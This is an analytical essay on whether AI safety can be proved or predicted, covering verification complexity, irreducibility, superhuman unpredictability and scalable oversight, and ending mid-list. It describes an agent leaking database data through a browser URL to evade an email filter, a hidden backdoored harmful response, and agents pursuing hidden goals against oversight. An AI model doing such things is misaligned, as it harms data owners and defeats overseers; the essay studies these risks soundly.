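The inputs are a serious difficulty, but engineers can prove that a program meets its specification even when it is written in a general-purpose language. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory. Its developers wrote it mostly in C, a language in which one could also write a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues,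 reports a proof that the C code always does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof, which a computer checked, had about 200,000 lines. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that the team could reuse.

The halting problem was no obstacle because the developers had designed the kernel so that they could explain why each part worked, and the proof spells out that explanation. Nobody wrote the weights of a trained network, so designers who want to verify the network have no such explanation to start from.

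Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any checker that finishes in a finite time can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour. For each such checker, he constructs a series of systems that behave well in the part it examines and badly elsewhere. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the same argument about any finite set of tests. Both are right about testing, because a program can pass a test on every whole number up to a million and still fail at 1,000,001. Testers can add new tests after each update without ever catching up.

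But a checker that reads the code can do better than one that only samples the program's behaviour. If a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, for example, one line of algebra proves that the output is always even, for infinitely many inputs, without anyone running the program. Gumbau Mezquita's construction doesn't apply to such proofs, because they don't depend on sampling.

### Machines that must stop

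Melo and colleagues want to avoid the halting problem by building AI systems that are certain to halt. A standard trained network already halts, because it computes each output with a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a "judge" program could examine the output for each one. This would take impractically long for most networks, but it would eventually finish, so whether the network ever gives an output that the judge rejects is decidable.

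Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. The marker might never come, so operators cut the model off after a fixed number of tokens. But an AI agent runs the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no such limit. With some reasoning models, researchers suppress the marker that ends the reasoning and insert the word "Wait", because the answers improve when the model reasons longer.

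Melo and colleagues propose a counter that would force the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose a reward that shrinks as the system keeps running, and claim that this guarantees halting too. That claim is doubtful, because a shrinking reward gives the system a reason to stop but doesn't force it to. Halting also doesn't make a system safe, since a program can do harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues accept this and claim only that halting makes the question of safety decidable.

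Gumbau Mezquita answers that their method works for only one machine at a time. He accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, verify any one fixed finite system. But an AI system that modifies itself keeps becoming a different system, so he wants a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might reach. He argues that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules this out. For any program P, one can write a logical formula that describes a complete record of P running until it halts. Some finite structure satisfies the formula if and only if P halts. A method for determining what is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

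On a fixed computer, however, self-modification doesn't bring the halting problem back. A device with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and its program is stored in that memory, so rewriting the program only moves the device from one of those states to another. A search through all the states, with every possible input at each step, therefore includes every version of itself that the device could become. Gumbau Mezquita's answer applies only to a system that can keep acquiring memory, for example by copying itself to other computers.

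Gumbau Mezquita has a separate theorem about self-modification, where a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next modification will change its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. He infers that designers can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, which he no longer considers general.

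This inference again moves from all programs to a particular one. Suppose a chess program adds a new opening to its repertoire every day. A timer makes it answer within a minute, and a filter replaces any illegal move with a legal one. Although the program keeps changing, it is easy to prove that it will always answer in time with a legal move, because the first version has the timer and the filter, and no modification ever changes either.

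Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a program that cannot rewrite its own filter is not fully self-modifying. He accepts that designers can avoid the theorem by permitting only certain modifications, though this limits what the system can become. So the disagreement is partly about what should count as general. The mathematics does not require designers to permit every modification.

He also doubts that a second AI system could supervise the first. In his view, a supervisor able to judge a general AI system must be general too, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But the supervisor could require the AI system to supply a proof that its next action is safe. A short program can check such a proof line by line, just as someone who cannot factor 8051 can still multiply 83 by 97. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and accepts that the checking would be fast, but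 objects that the AI system could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex. That is a real limitation, but it doesn't lead to an endless series of supervisors.

### What checking costs

Exhaustive search is little help to designers who have to decide by a deadline. A device with only 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is 20 billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that checked 10^18 states a second would need more than 10^64 years. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for limits nearer 2^80, a number of states the same machine could check in two weeks.

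Searching through every state is the crudest method, though. The seL4 kernel has far more than 2^300 possible states, and researchers verified it without checking them one by one. But complexity theorists have good reason to think that a more efficient method doesn't always exist for trained networks.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results on this question. In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU network is a common type of neural network in which each unit adds up its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Once you fix which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But each unit can either output zero or pass its sum on, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations.

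A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, even if finding one is hard. Here a solution is an input that makes the network violate the property, and anyone can check it by running the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

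Yao asks the opposite question, whether a system is safe on every input, and shows that this problem is coNP-complete. The two results describe the same difficulty. A single harmful input proves a system unsafe, but nobody knows a similarly short kind of proof that works for every safe system.

His proof uses formulas of elementary logic, built from "and", "or" and "not". For any such formula, one can build a system that takes a true or false value for each of the formula's variables. The system gives a safe output if those values make the formula true, and a harmful output otherwise. The system is safe if and only if the formula is true for all values, so a fast safety checker could also quickly recognise formulas that are always true. No one has found a fast way to do this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

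Yao extends the result to checkers that tolerate a small error rate, but only if the tolerance is below the smallest error rate that is possible without being zero. If the input has n bits and all inputs count equally, that smallest rate is 1/2^n. For 300 bits, it is about 5 × 10^−91. Yao nevertheless writes that a tolerance of one in a billion is inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. His own theorem doesn't support this, because 1/2^30 is already below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover that tolerance for inputs of 30 bits or more. Testers can even establish such a rate by sampling. About three billion random trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that the trials resemble real use. (They won't resemble it if people are deliberately looking for inputs that make the system fail.)

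*The Alignment Trap* also makes claims that go much further than this theorem. Yao argues that safety through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Designers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, he says, but they would need the full list to choose examples that teach every rule. Yet networks learn to recognise handwritten sevens they have never seen, although nobody has listed all the ways to write a seven. Nothing guarantees that they will recognise every seven, so the argument shows at most that training on examples doesn't by itself prove a system safe.

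For transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, Großmann cites a result by Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) that shows verification is even harder. They studied an idealised version in which each step of the calculation draws on exactly one earlier position in the text, although real transformers mix information from many. Verifying even simple properties of these idealised networks is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for such problems, whereas the previous two results depend on an unproved belief.

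Gumbau Mezquita has a result of this kind for his finite systems, but he overstates it. He shows that checking one of them can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. He then claims that some cases take exponential time if the classes P and PSPACE differ. But that assumption rules out only methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and many running times grow faster than that but slower than exponentially.

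### What "worst case" means

All of these results describe the worst case. They imply that any method will be slow on some networks, and that the slowest cases get rapidly slower as networks grow, but the method may still be fast on the network a particular team has built. Similarly, factoring is hard in general, but you can factor 8051 in a minute if you notice that it is a difference of two squares.

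Despite his title, Großmann's claim about verification is only that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Alignment here means that a system acts in accordance with human intentions or values. He says the worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. But he adds that worst cases are still the right standard for a general guarantee, and that even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

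Yao argues that the distinction between worst and average cases hardly matters for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong aims would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input rather than just good behaviour on average. But the complexity results are about the worst network to check, not the worst input for a given network, and a system doesn't make its own network harder to check by looking for gaps in its safeguards.

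Designers can try to build networks that are easy to check, although ordinary training selects only for performance. They have more reason to fear the worst case if they didn't train the network themselves, because a person who tampered with it would want to make it hard to check. Yao describes how somebody could hide a harmful response behind a secret key, so that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code.

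### What a proof leaves out

Even a complete proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and only if the proof's assumptions hold. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the hardware, several hundred lines of low-level code, and the compiler that translates C into machine instructions all worked correctly. It also showed only that the kernel matched its specification, so any mistake in the specification would also have been in the kernel.

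People can state fairly exactly what a kernel should do, but it is much harder to state what would count as harm by an AI system that answers any question or acts on the internet. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that someone could write perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge program already exists. They run it on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless dummy, which lets them guarantee safety without analysing the network. The guarantee is only that the judge approves of whatever comes out. If it approves of a harmful answer, that answer goes through and the proof is still correct. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

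McCann gives an example of a property that is too narrow. An agent can send emails, search a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent finds sensitive data in the database, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in the browser. The data leaves the company even though the filter worked and no email contained anything sensitive. McCann's gatekeeper would check the browser's requests too, but he warns that it enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

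Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made a similar point with a horror story that Alfonseca and colleagues retell. A man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for 200 pounds. Soon afterwards he learns that his son has died in an accident at work. The son's employer offers him 200 pounds, which fulfills the wish exactly as he stated it.

A proof's assumptions about the world can fail even when the property being proved is the right one. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows, this is harmless. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes useful to someone who wants to do harm. The designers could not have included this pathogen in their model of the world, because it didn't exist when they wrote the proof. At most they could have assumed that nothing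 like it would appear.

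## Can a complex system be predicted without running it?

Designers who can't prove a system is safe can still try to predict what it will do. A prediction can be useful without being certain, so the theorems about proof don't rule it out. But two other limits apply even to someone who knows every rule the system follows. One is chaos, in which small measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless. The other is computational irreducibility, which means nobody can find the outcome with much less work than it takes to run the system step by step.

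### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, two states that start very close together move apart exponentially. If the error in measuring the starting state is δ₀, then after a time t it has grown to about

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/T)

where T is the time an error takes to double. (Physicists usually write this as δ₀e^(λt) and call λ the Lyapunov exponent.) The formula holds only while the error is small compared with the range of states the system can be in.

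Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would keep the forecast useful for about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another ten days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10¹¹⁰ times more accurate than today's.

Even with perfect instruments, forecasts would still be limited because computers round off numbers. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, notes that ordinary computers store between seven and sixteen decimal digits of each number. If errors doubled every day, an error in the sixteenth digit would spoil the forecast after about 53 days.

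Simple rules can produce chaos. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. From 0.1 you get 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, and the twelfth result is 0.6. From 0.1001 the twelfth result is 0.0096. You can still find the result after n steps without working through the earlier ones, by multiplying the starting number by 2ⁿ and dropping the whole part. A forecaster who gets it wrong needed to measure the starting number to more digits, not to do more computation.

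### Two rules for colouring squares

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, introduced the idea of computational irreducibility and developed it by studying cellular automata. In the simplest kind, you start with a row of white squares, colour some of them black, and then fill in the rows below one at a time. The colour of each new square depends only on the colours of the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. A rule sets the new square's colour for each of the eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

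Rule 90 makes a new square black if exactly one of the squares to its upper left and upper right is black. With black as 1 and white as 0, each new number is 1 if the sum of those two numbers is odd and 0 if it is even. Pascal's triangle is built by the same addition, so if row 0 has a single black square, the black squares in row n correspond to the odd binomial coefficients C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In row 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two ends are black. The squares between these five positions are also white.

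This gives a shortcut. The square i places to the right of the centre in row n has the colour of C(n, (n + i)/2), or is white if n + i is odd. The square 40 places to the right of the centre in row 1,000, for example, has the coefficient C(1000, 520). This number has about 300 digits, but you don't have to calculate it. Édouard Lucas proved that C(n, k) is odd exactly when every power of 2 that makes up k also appears in n. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8 and 520 is 512 + 8, the coefficient is odd and the square is black. Filling in the pattern down to that row would mean working out about a million squares.

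Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) writes it as

new square = left ⊕ (middle ∨ right)

where ∨ means that at least one of the two is black and ⊕ means that exactly one of its two sides holds. From a single black square, the centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, and nobody has found a formula for how it goes on. The starting row is known exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow. Like Pomerance with his number, the forecaster lacks only a computation.

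The claim that Rule 30 has no shortcut is a conjecture. Wolfram has offered prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column: whether it eventually repeats, how often each colour occurs, and how much computation it takes to find the colour of a given square. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts but does not answer these questions. Lucas's test for Rule 90 compares the binary digits of two numbers, and a machine needs only two internal states to carry it out, because it only has to track whether it has found a mismatch. A machine computing Rule 30's centre column from the binary digits of the row number, starting with the last digit, would need at least 8,191 states. A bigger machine or a different method might still work.

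How a pattern looks is a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut. Rule 90 also produces what looks like disorder if the first row is random, and Tabatabaei Ghomi gives it as an example of the class of rules for which Wolfram says there is no shortcut. But the shortcut still works, because the pattern from any first row is the sum of the patterns from each of its black squares, using the same odd-or-even arithmetic.

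### Wolfram's trade-off

Wolfram thinks that designers can make a powerful AI system fully predictable only by giving up much of its power. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are all equivalent in the kinds of computation they can do. A person who tries to predict such a system is then no more sophisticated than the system, and can't expect to work out its behaviour faster than the system produces it. He argues in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* that using an AI system to make the prediction wouldn't help, because the principle applies to that system too.

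Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applies this to an AI that should "never do anything bad". He argues that nobody can guarantee what will happen if the AI's behaviour or its environment is irreducible. Designers could avoid surprises by making the system reducible, but then it couldn't use "the full power of computation". In Reason's interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he says that an AI held to what people can predict "can't do very much".

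The principle is a conjecture, and it concerns what systems can compute, not how efficiently they do it. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of bacteria that each divide in two every generation. One program counts them by adding one for every bacterium in every generation, which takes over a billion additions for 30 generations. Another doubles the number 30 times. Both programs can run on the same computer, and the second can predict the first one's result. Likewise, a system may be as sophisticated as its designers and still go through many steps that they can skip when predicting it.

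Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict. In Rule 30, for example, the leftmost square that the pattern has reached is always black. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 for a million rows and prints the colour of the centre square. If the conjecture is right, nobody can find its output with much less work than the program does. But anyone who reads the program can see that it will print "black" or "white" and will never delete a file. So an irreducible system can still have a guaranteed safety property.

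Wolfram's conclusion also depends on bad behaviour not falling into such a pocket. He asserts this for any realistic definition of an AI doing something "crazy", but doesn't prove it. The claim is more plausible when the harm depends on a long chain of later events, as with advice that turns out badly years afterwards, than when the harm is a specific action, such as opening a particular valve.

His own description of ChatGPT also weakens the link between power and irreducibility, because it shows that a system can be very useful without doing anything irreducible. He writes that data passes through such a network once, without the looping that irreducible computation needs, and that ChatGPT in practice does almost entirely "quite shallow" computation. Yet it was useful enough to prompt his essay. He adds that a model that keeps rereading its own text could perhaps carry out any computation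 in a formal sense. Reasoning models and agents loop for much longer than the ChatGPT of 2023 did, so designers can't count on their computation staying shallow.

### Four hours with Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated the dangers of AI for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). According to the episode notes for MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because it may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared. Irreducibility came up within the first seven minutes and again an hour and three quarters in.

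Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent much of their discussion talking past each other. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who shares Yudkowsky's fears, describes how Yudkowsky would say that AI will do bad things and Wolfram would ask what "bad" really is. Wolfram also argued that an AI might have a valid understanding of physics totally alien to ours. The listener thought this was beside the point, because people can still ask, in their own terms, whether the AI will kill them. A commenter on the post recalls Yudkowsky comparing himself to a man who reports a forest fire and is told to define fire first.

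The same listener thought the conversation improved in the second hour, when Wolfram began to consider how accidental quirks of machine learning could lead to unwanted behaviour later. On this account, Wolfram came to accept that an AI would probably have at least one unintended goal, but not that such a goal would usually be deadly. He seemed to think of possible goals as like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which finds a place in some environment. At the end he told Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because the two didn't share the same intuitions.

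Another listener, in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), was more patient and thought Yudkowsky and Wolfram "find one another by the 4th hour". Neither listener mentions anything Yudkowsky conceded.

One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on irreducibility, although Wolfram kept returning to it. This seems right. MIRI (2025), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. Astronomers could predict such an impact without knowing where each fragment would land, and Yudkowsky similarly claims to know roughly how things will end without knowing the steps. Irreducibility doesn't make every outcome unpredictable. If it did, it would undermine his confidence in disaster as much as a designer's confidence in safety. The two men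 therefore still had to argue about whether most unintended goals are deadly, a question about AI systems and not about computation in general.

### How exact a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, objects more generally that computational irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if a forecast must be perfect, covering every case, unlimited time, or every detail. People call eclipses predictable even though no science meets that standard.

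Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that saying there is "no formula" for the outcome doesn't help much unless one also says which operations a formula may contain. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), by Hervé Zwirn, offers a stricter definition. A process that produces the values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on is irreducible if nobody can compute f(n) without following approximately the same path through all the earlier values.

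The full definition requires that no other method have a running time that grows more slowly as n increases. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that we can learn little from this about any run of limited length. Two programs whose running times grow at the same rate can still differ tenfold in speed, and the faster one can then predict the slower one. He also points out that people can often find approximate answers with little computation when finding exact ones isn't feasible. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest route through any list of towns, but there are fast methods for finding a fairly short one.

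He also cites 2006 work on cellular automata by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who grouped neighbouring squares into blocks and gave each block a single colour. Rule 110 can run any computer program given the right first row, yet its blocks can follow a much simpler rule that is easy to predict. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is Rule 0, which turns every square white. The result is predictable only because the blocks leave out almost everything that Rule 110 does. Zwirn adds that this method does not seem to work on Rule 30 at all.

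When a question has only two possible answers, a forecaster can't give an approximate answer but can give a probability. Meteorologists grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened each day, then averages the totals over all the days. A perfect forecaster scores 0. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, two forecasters each pick the right weather on six days out of ten. The one who always claims to be 60% sure scores 0.48, and the one who always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.66. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every day would score 0.5, so the first forecaster does slightly better than that and the second does worse. Nobody who hasn't done the computation has a good reason to give a probability much different from 50% for a distant square in Rule 30's centre column.

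Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that an irreducible system can still be predictable. But his argument doesn't guarantee that the prediction will be useful, because that depends on how much detail the question requires.

### Running a copy first

Somebody has to run an irreducible computation to learn its outcome, but designers can also do this before they release the system. They can give a copy of the network an input and see what it does. If the released system uses the same random seed and the same order of arithmetic, it will give the same output for that input. Similarly, anyone who computes a million rows of Rule 30 on Monday can predict exactly what another computer will find when it computes the same rows on Tuesday.

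The difficulty is that the world will supply inputs that the designers never tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Wolfram gives the example of an earthquake unlike any before it, and says that people will not know how an AI responds until it happens. (How much a sample of inputs can reveal about the rest is a question for statistics.)

An agent is harder to predict because its next input depends on what it has just done and how people or other machines have reacted. To find out how a long task will go, the designers would need to copy those surroundings as well as the network. Only the network can be copied exactly, and in a chaotic environment small differences between the copied surroundings and the real ones will grow. If a customer answers an email an hour later than in the test run, the agent may already have done something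 else.

### Molecules and pressure

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Their collisions are chaotic, so nobody can predict where one of them will be a second from now. But the air's pressure is easy to predict with the formula P = NkT/V, where N is the number of molecules, k is a constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. Pressure comes from many separate impacts, whose variations largely cancel. When N contributions are independent and of similar size, their total typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√N. That is 10% for a hundred contributions and about six parts in a trillion for the litre of air.

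Rule 30 has a modest regularity of this kind. If you colour each square of the first row by tossing a fair coin, every later square has a probability of exactly 1/2 of being black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this theorem, but its proof wrongly assumes that combining a fair coin toss with another variable gives a fair result even when the two are related. The theorem is still true, because each later square depends on a limited stretch of the first row, and changing the leftmost square of that stretch always changes the later square. Exactly half of the ways to colour the stretch therefore make the later square black. Nobody has proved a similar result for the centre column that grows from a single black square.

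Wolfram compares the bits inside AI systems to molecules and expects people to observe only aggregates. He thinks AI systems may have overall laws, perhaps more like those of psychology than physics.

Asking which exact words an AI system will use in its ten-thousandth answer, or in what order an agent will open the files on a computer, is like asking about the single molecule. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) points out that developers may know a system's ultimate goals without knowing the steps it will take towards them. Asking how long a system's answers are on average, or what share of ordinary requests it will refuse next week, is more like asking about pressure. Designers can often answer those questions from past use, without tracing any single answer through the network.

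However, a gas's pressure is steady only because its molecules don't all move the same way at once. A million copies of one network have identical weights, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. If that input spreads among users, their average behavior can change overnight.

Designers can sometimes predict from an AI's average behaviour whether it will ever do serious harm. Suppose a medical assistant gives ten million answers a day and recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000. If the errors are independent, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day, and between 80 and 120 on most days. Nobody can predict which patients will get them, but some almost certainly will. Suppose instead that an agent does harm only if it receives one odd instruction while it has access to a hospital's records. Its average behaviour is almost no help in predicting whether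 that will happen. The designers could find out what the agent would do by giving a copy the same instruction, but only if they thought of that instruction.

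## What can designers know about a system smarter than they are?

A forecaster with good measurements and plenty of computing time may still fail to predict a system because it is better at its task than he is. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this difficulty when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar. The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him as saying that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

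An author has to decide what a brilliant character does next, and an author who could always think of the brilliant thing to do would be as brilliant as the character. Authors can get around this a little by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by arranging the plot so that a mediocre plan succeeds. Designers of a system more capable than themselves can't use these methods, because they don't write what happens next.

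### The winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky thinks people can still know a good deal about such a system. In *Belief in Intelligence* he asks what it means for a weak player like himself to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better at chess than a lesser grandmaster. He would guess the same next move for both players, the best one he could find himself. His belief is about the outcome of the game. He expects Kasparov to win, although he can't predict the final position.

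The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, puts a number on this. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. For an opponent 800 points stronger, roughly the gap between a good club player and a world champion, this is 1/101. You can expect to score about 0.01 per game, and your opponent about 0.99. Now suppose that you could guess each of his moves correctly half the time, which is generous. You would get all the moves of a 40-move game right about once in a trillion games. You can be nearly sure of the result without being sure of any move that leads to it.

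Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger doesn't know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. An astronomer usually has to work forward from a planet's current position to predict where it will be, whereas the passenger can predict the destination without knowing the starting point or the route.

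Being unable to predict a strong player's moves is different from facing random ones. *Vingean uncertainty* gives a thought experiment in which you write down, for every position, how likely you think each move is for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On any given turn you expect the same moves from both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue does, it has probably found something you missed. You can hold these expectations together because you lack the computing power to work out which games would follow from your own probabilities. The article uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of the actions and surer of the outcome.

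A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that none of this is remarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. The commenter adds that nobody knows how Kasparov wins, but that this is "merely ignorance, not mysteriousness", which is claim (2) again. I think the commenter is right that the pattern doesn't require great intelligence, because it appears wherever something adjusts its actions to reach a fixed result. But an engineer who knew the weather could predict when the thermostat would switch, whereas a weak player who sees the whole board still can't predict Kasparov's moves.

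### What the forecast depends on

The passenger has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, that she can plan a route, and that she knows the city. A chess player likewise has to know his opponent's goal, his opponent's skill, and the rules.

The rules of chess limit what a stronger player can do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent with internet access has no comparable list of legal moves. It may find a flaw in another company's software that the agent's own designers don't know about.

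People usually judge skill from a record of past performance. Kasparov's chess rating, for example, summarises many games against opponents whose strength was also known. A new system that is better than anything before it has no such record on the tasks where it is better, so its designers have to extrapolate from easier tasks.

The most serious difficulty is knowing the system's goal. Suppose your opponent is 800 points stronger than you, but you think there is a 10% chance that somebody has paid him to lose. If he can lose whenever he likes, that chance lowers his expected score from 0.99 to about 0.89. If he were 1,600 points stronger, it would be 0.90. However strong he is, you can't be more confident that he will win than that he wants to.

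If you are wrong about the goal, skill makes the outcome worse. A driver who secretly wants you to miss the flight is more likely to succeed if she knows the city well. You can infer from her skill that she will probably get what she wants, but not what she wants.

Deep Blue's programmers didn't have this problem, because they wrote the standard by which it chose its moves. When it made a strange move, they could conclude that it had probably found a better way to win. Designers of trained networks usually do have this problem, because training rewards certain outputs and leaves the resulting goals uncertain, as the next section explains. When a trained agent does something strange, it may have found a better way to do what the designers wanted, or it may be pursuing something else.

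Designers can predict some things about a smarter system without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a huge alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because more matter and energy would help with almost any aim. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that the laws of physics make some things impossible for everybody. Such predictions give designers some knowledge of a smarter system but little comfort, because a system would probably want more resources under a great many goals, most of which the designers would not have chosen.

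### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes both men in *Unpredictability of AI*, where he offers a proof that people can't predict the specific actions of a superintelligence even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
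3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument is sound for somebody who predicts every decision by thought alone, but it doesn't rule out predicting particular decisions. If a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it without being able to play like a grandmaster. Yampolskiy himself claims only that people can't predict such a system "precisely and consistently", and he allows that statistical predictions may still beat chance. In a simple enough domain, even predicting perfect play takes no great intelligence. Attentive children can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so they could predict that two superintelligent players would always draw.

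The third step also fails if the person has help. Anybody can install a strong chess program on two identical computers and use one to predict the other's moves. With its help, they can also play as well as the program, but they haven't become any better at chess themselves. So the proof limits what people can predict with their own minds. It doesn't rule out running a copy, although that has the drawbacks described in the previous section. Wolpert's theorems, by contrast, apply to every predictor, regardless of its intelligence or tools.

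Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This follows only if people must be able to predict a system's specific actions to guarantee its safety. But people can sometimes guarantee a property of a system's actions without predicting them. The owner of the chess program with a filter for illegal moves can't predict what it will play but can be certain that the move will be legal. It may well be impossible to write such a filter for harm in the open world, but that would be because harm is hard to define and detect, which would be true even of a system no smarter than its designers.

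### Checking and finding

Designers who can't foresee what a system will propose may still be able to judge the proposal when they see it. A beginner who can't find a forced checkmate in three moves can still confirm one by going through the opponent's possible replies. The factors of a large number are also easier to check than to find.

Other proposals are almost as hard to judge as to find. If Kasparov gives up his queen for an advantage that appears twenty moves later, a beginner will probably think the move is a mistake. To see that it is good, he would need to look ahead nearly as well as Kasparov did. Arbital, as quoted by Yampolskiy, discusses systems that win by means people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". A tenth-century engineer given the plans for a radio would have been in this position. He could have tested a finished radio by listening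 to it, but that kind of test comes too late if the device might be dangerous.

The checker's advantage is large when a good answer comes with a short demonstration that the checker can follow, and small when the answer can be judged only by its distant consequences. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight have tried to make more tasks checkable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several of their methods for letting a weaker system supervise a stronger one. In debate, for example, two strong systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work.

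### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the limits of this kind of supervision. They had language models play four games in which a Guard oversees a Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard.

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one hidden killer (the Houdini) by discussion and voting, while the killer eliminates one of them each night.
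- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard has to pick the right answer without seeing the source text.
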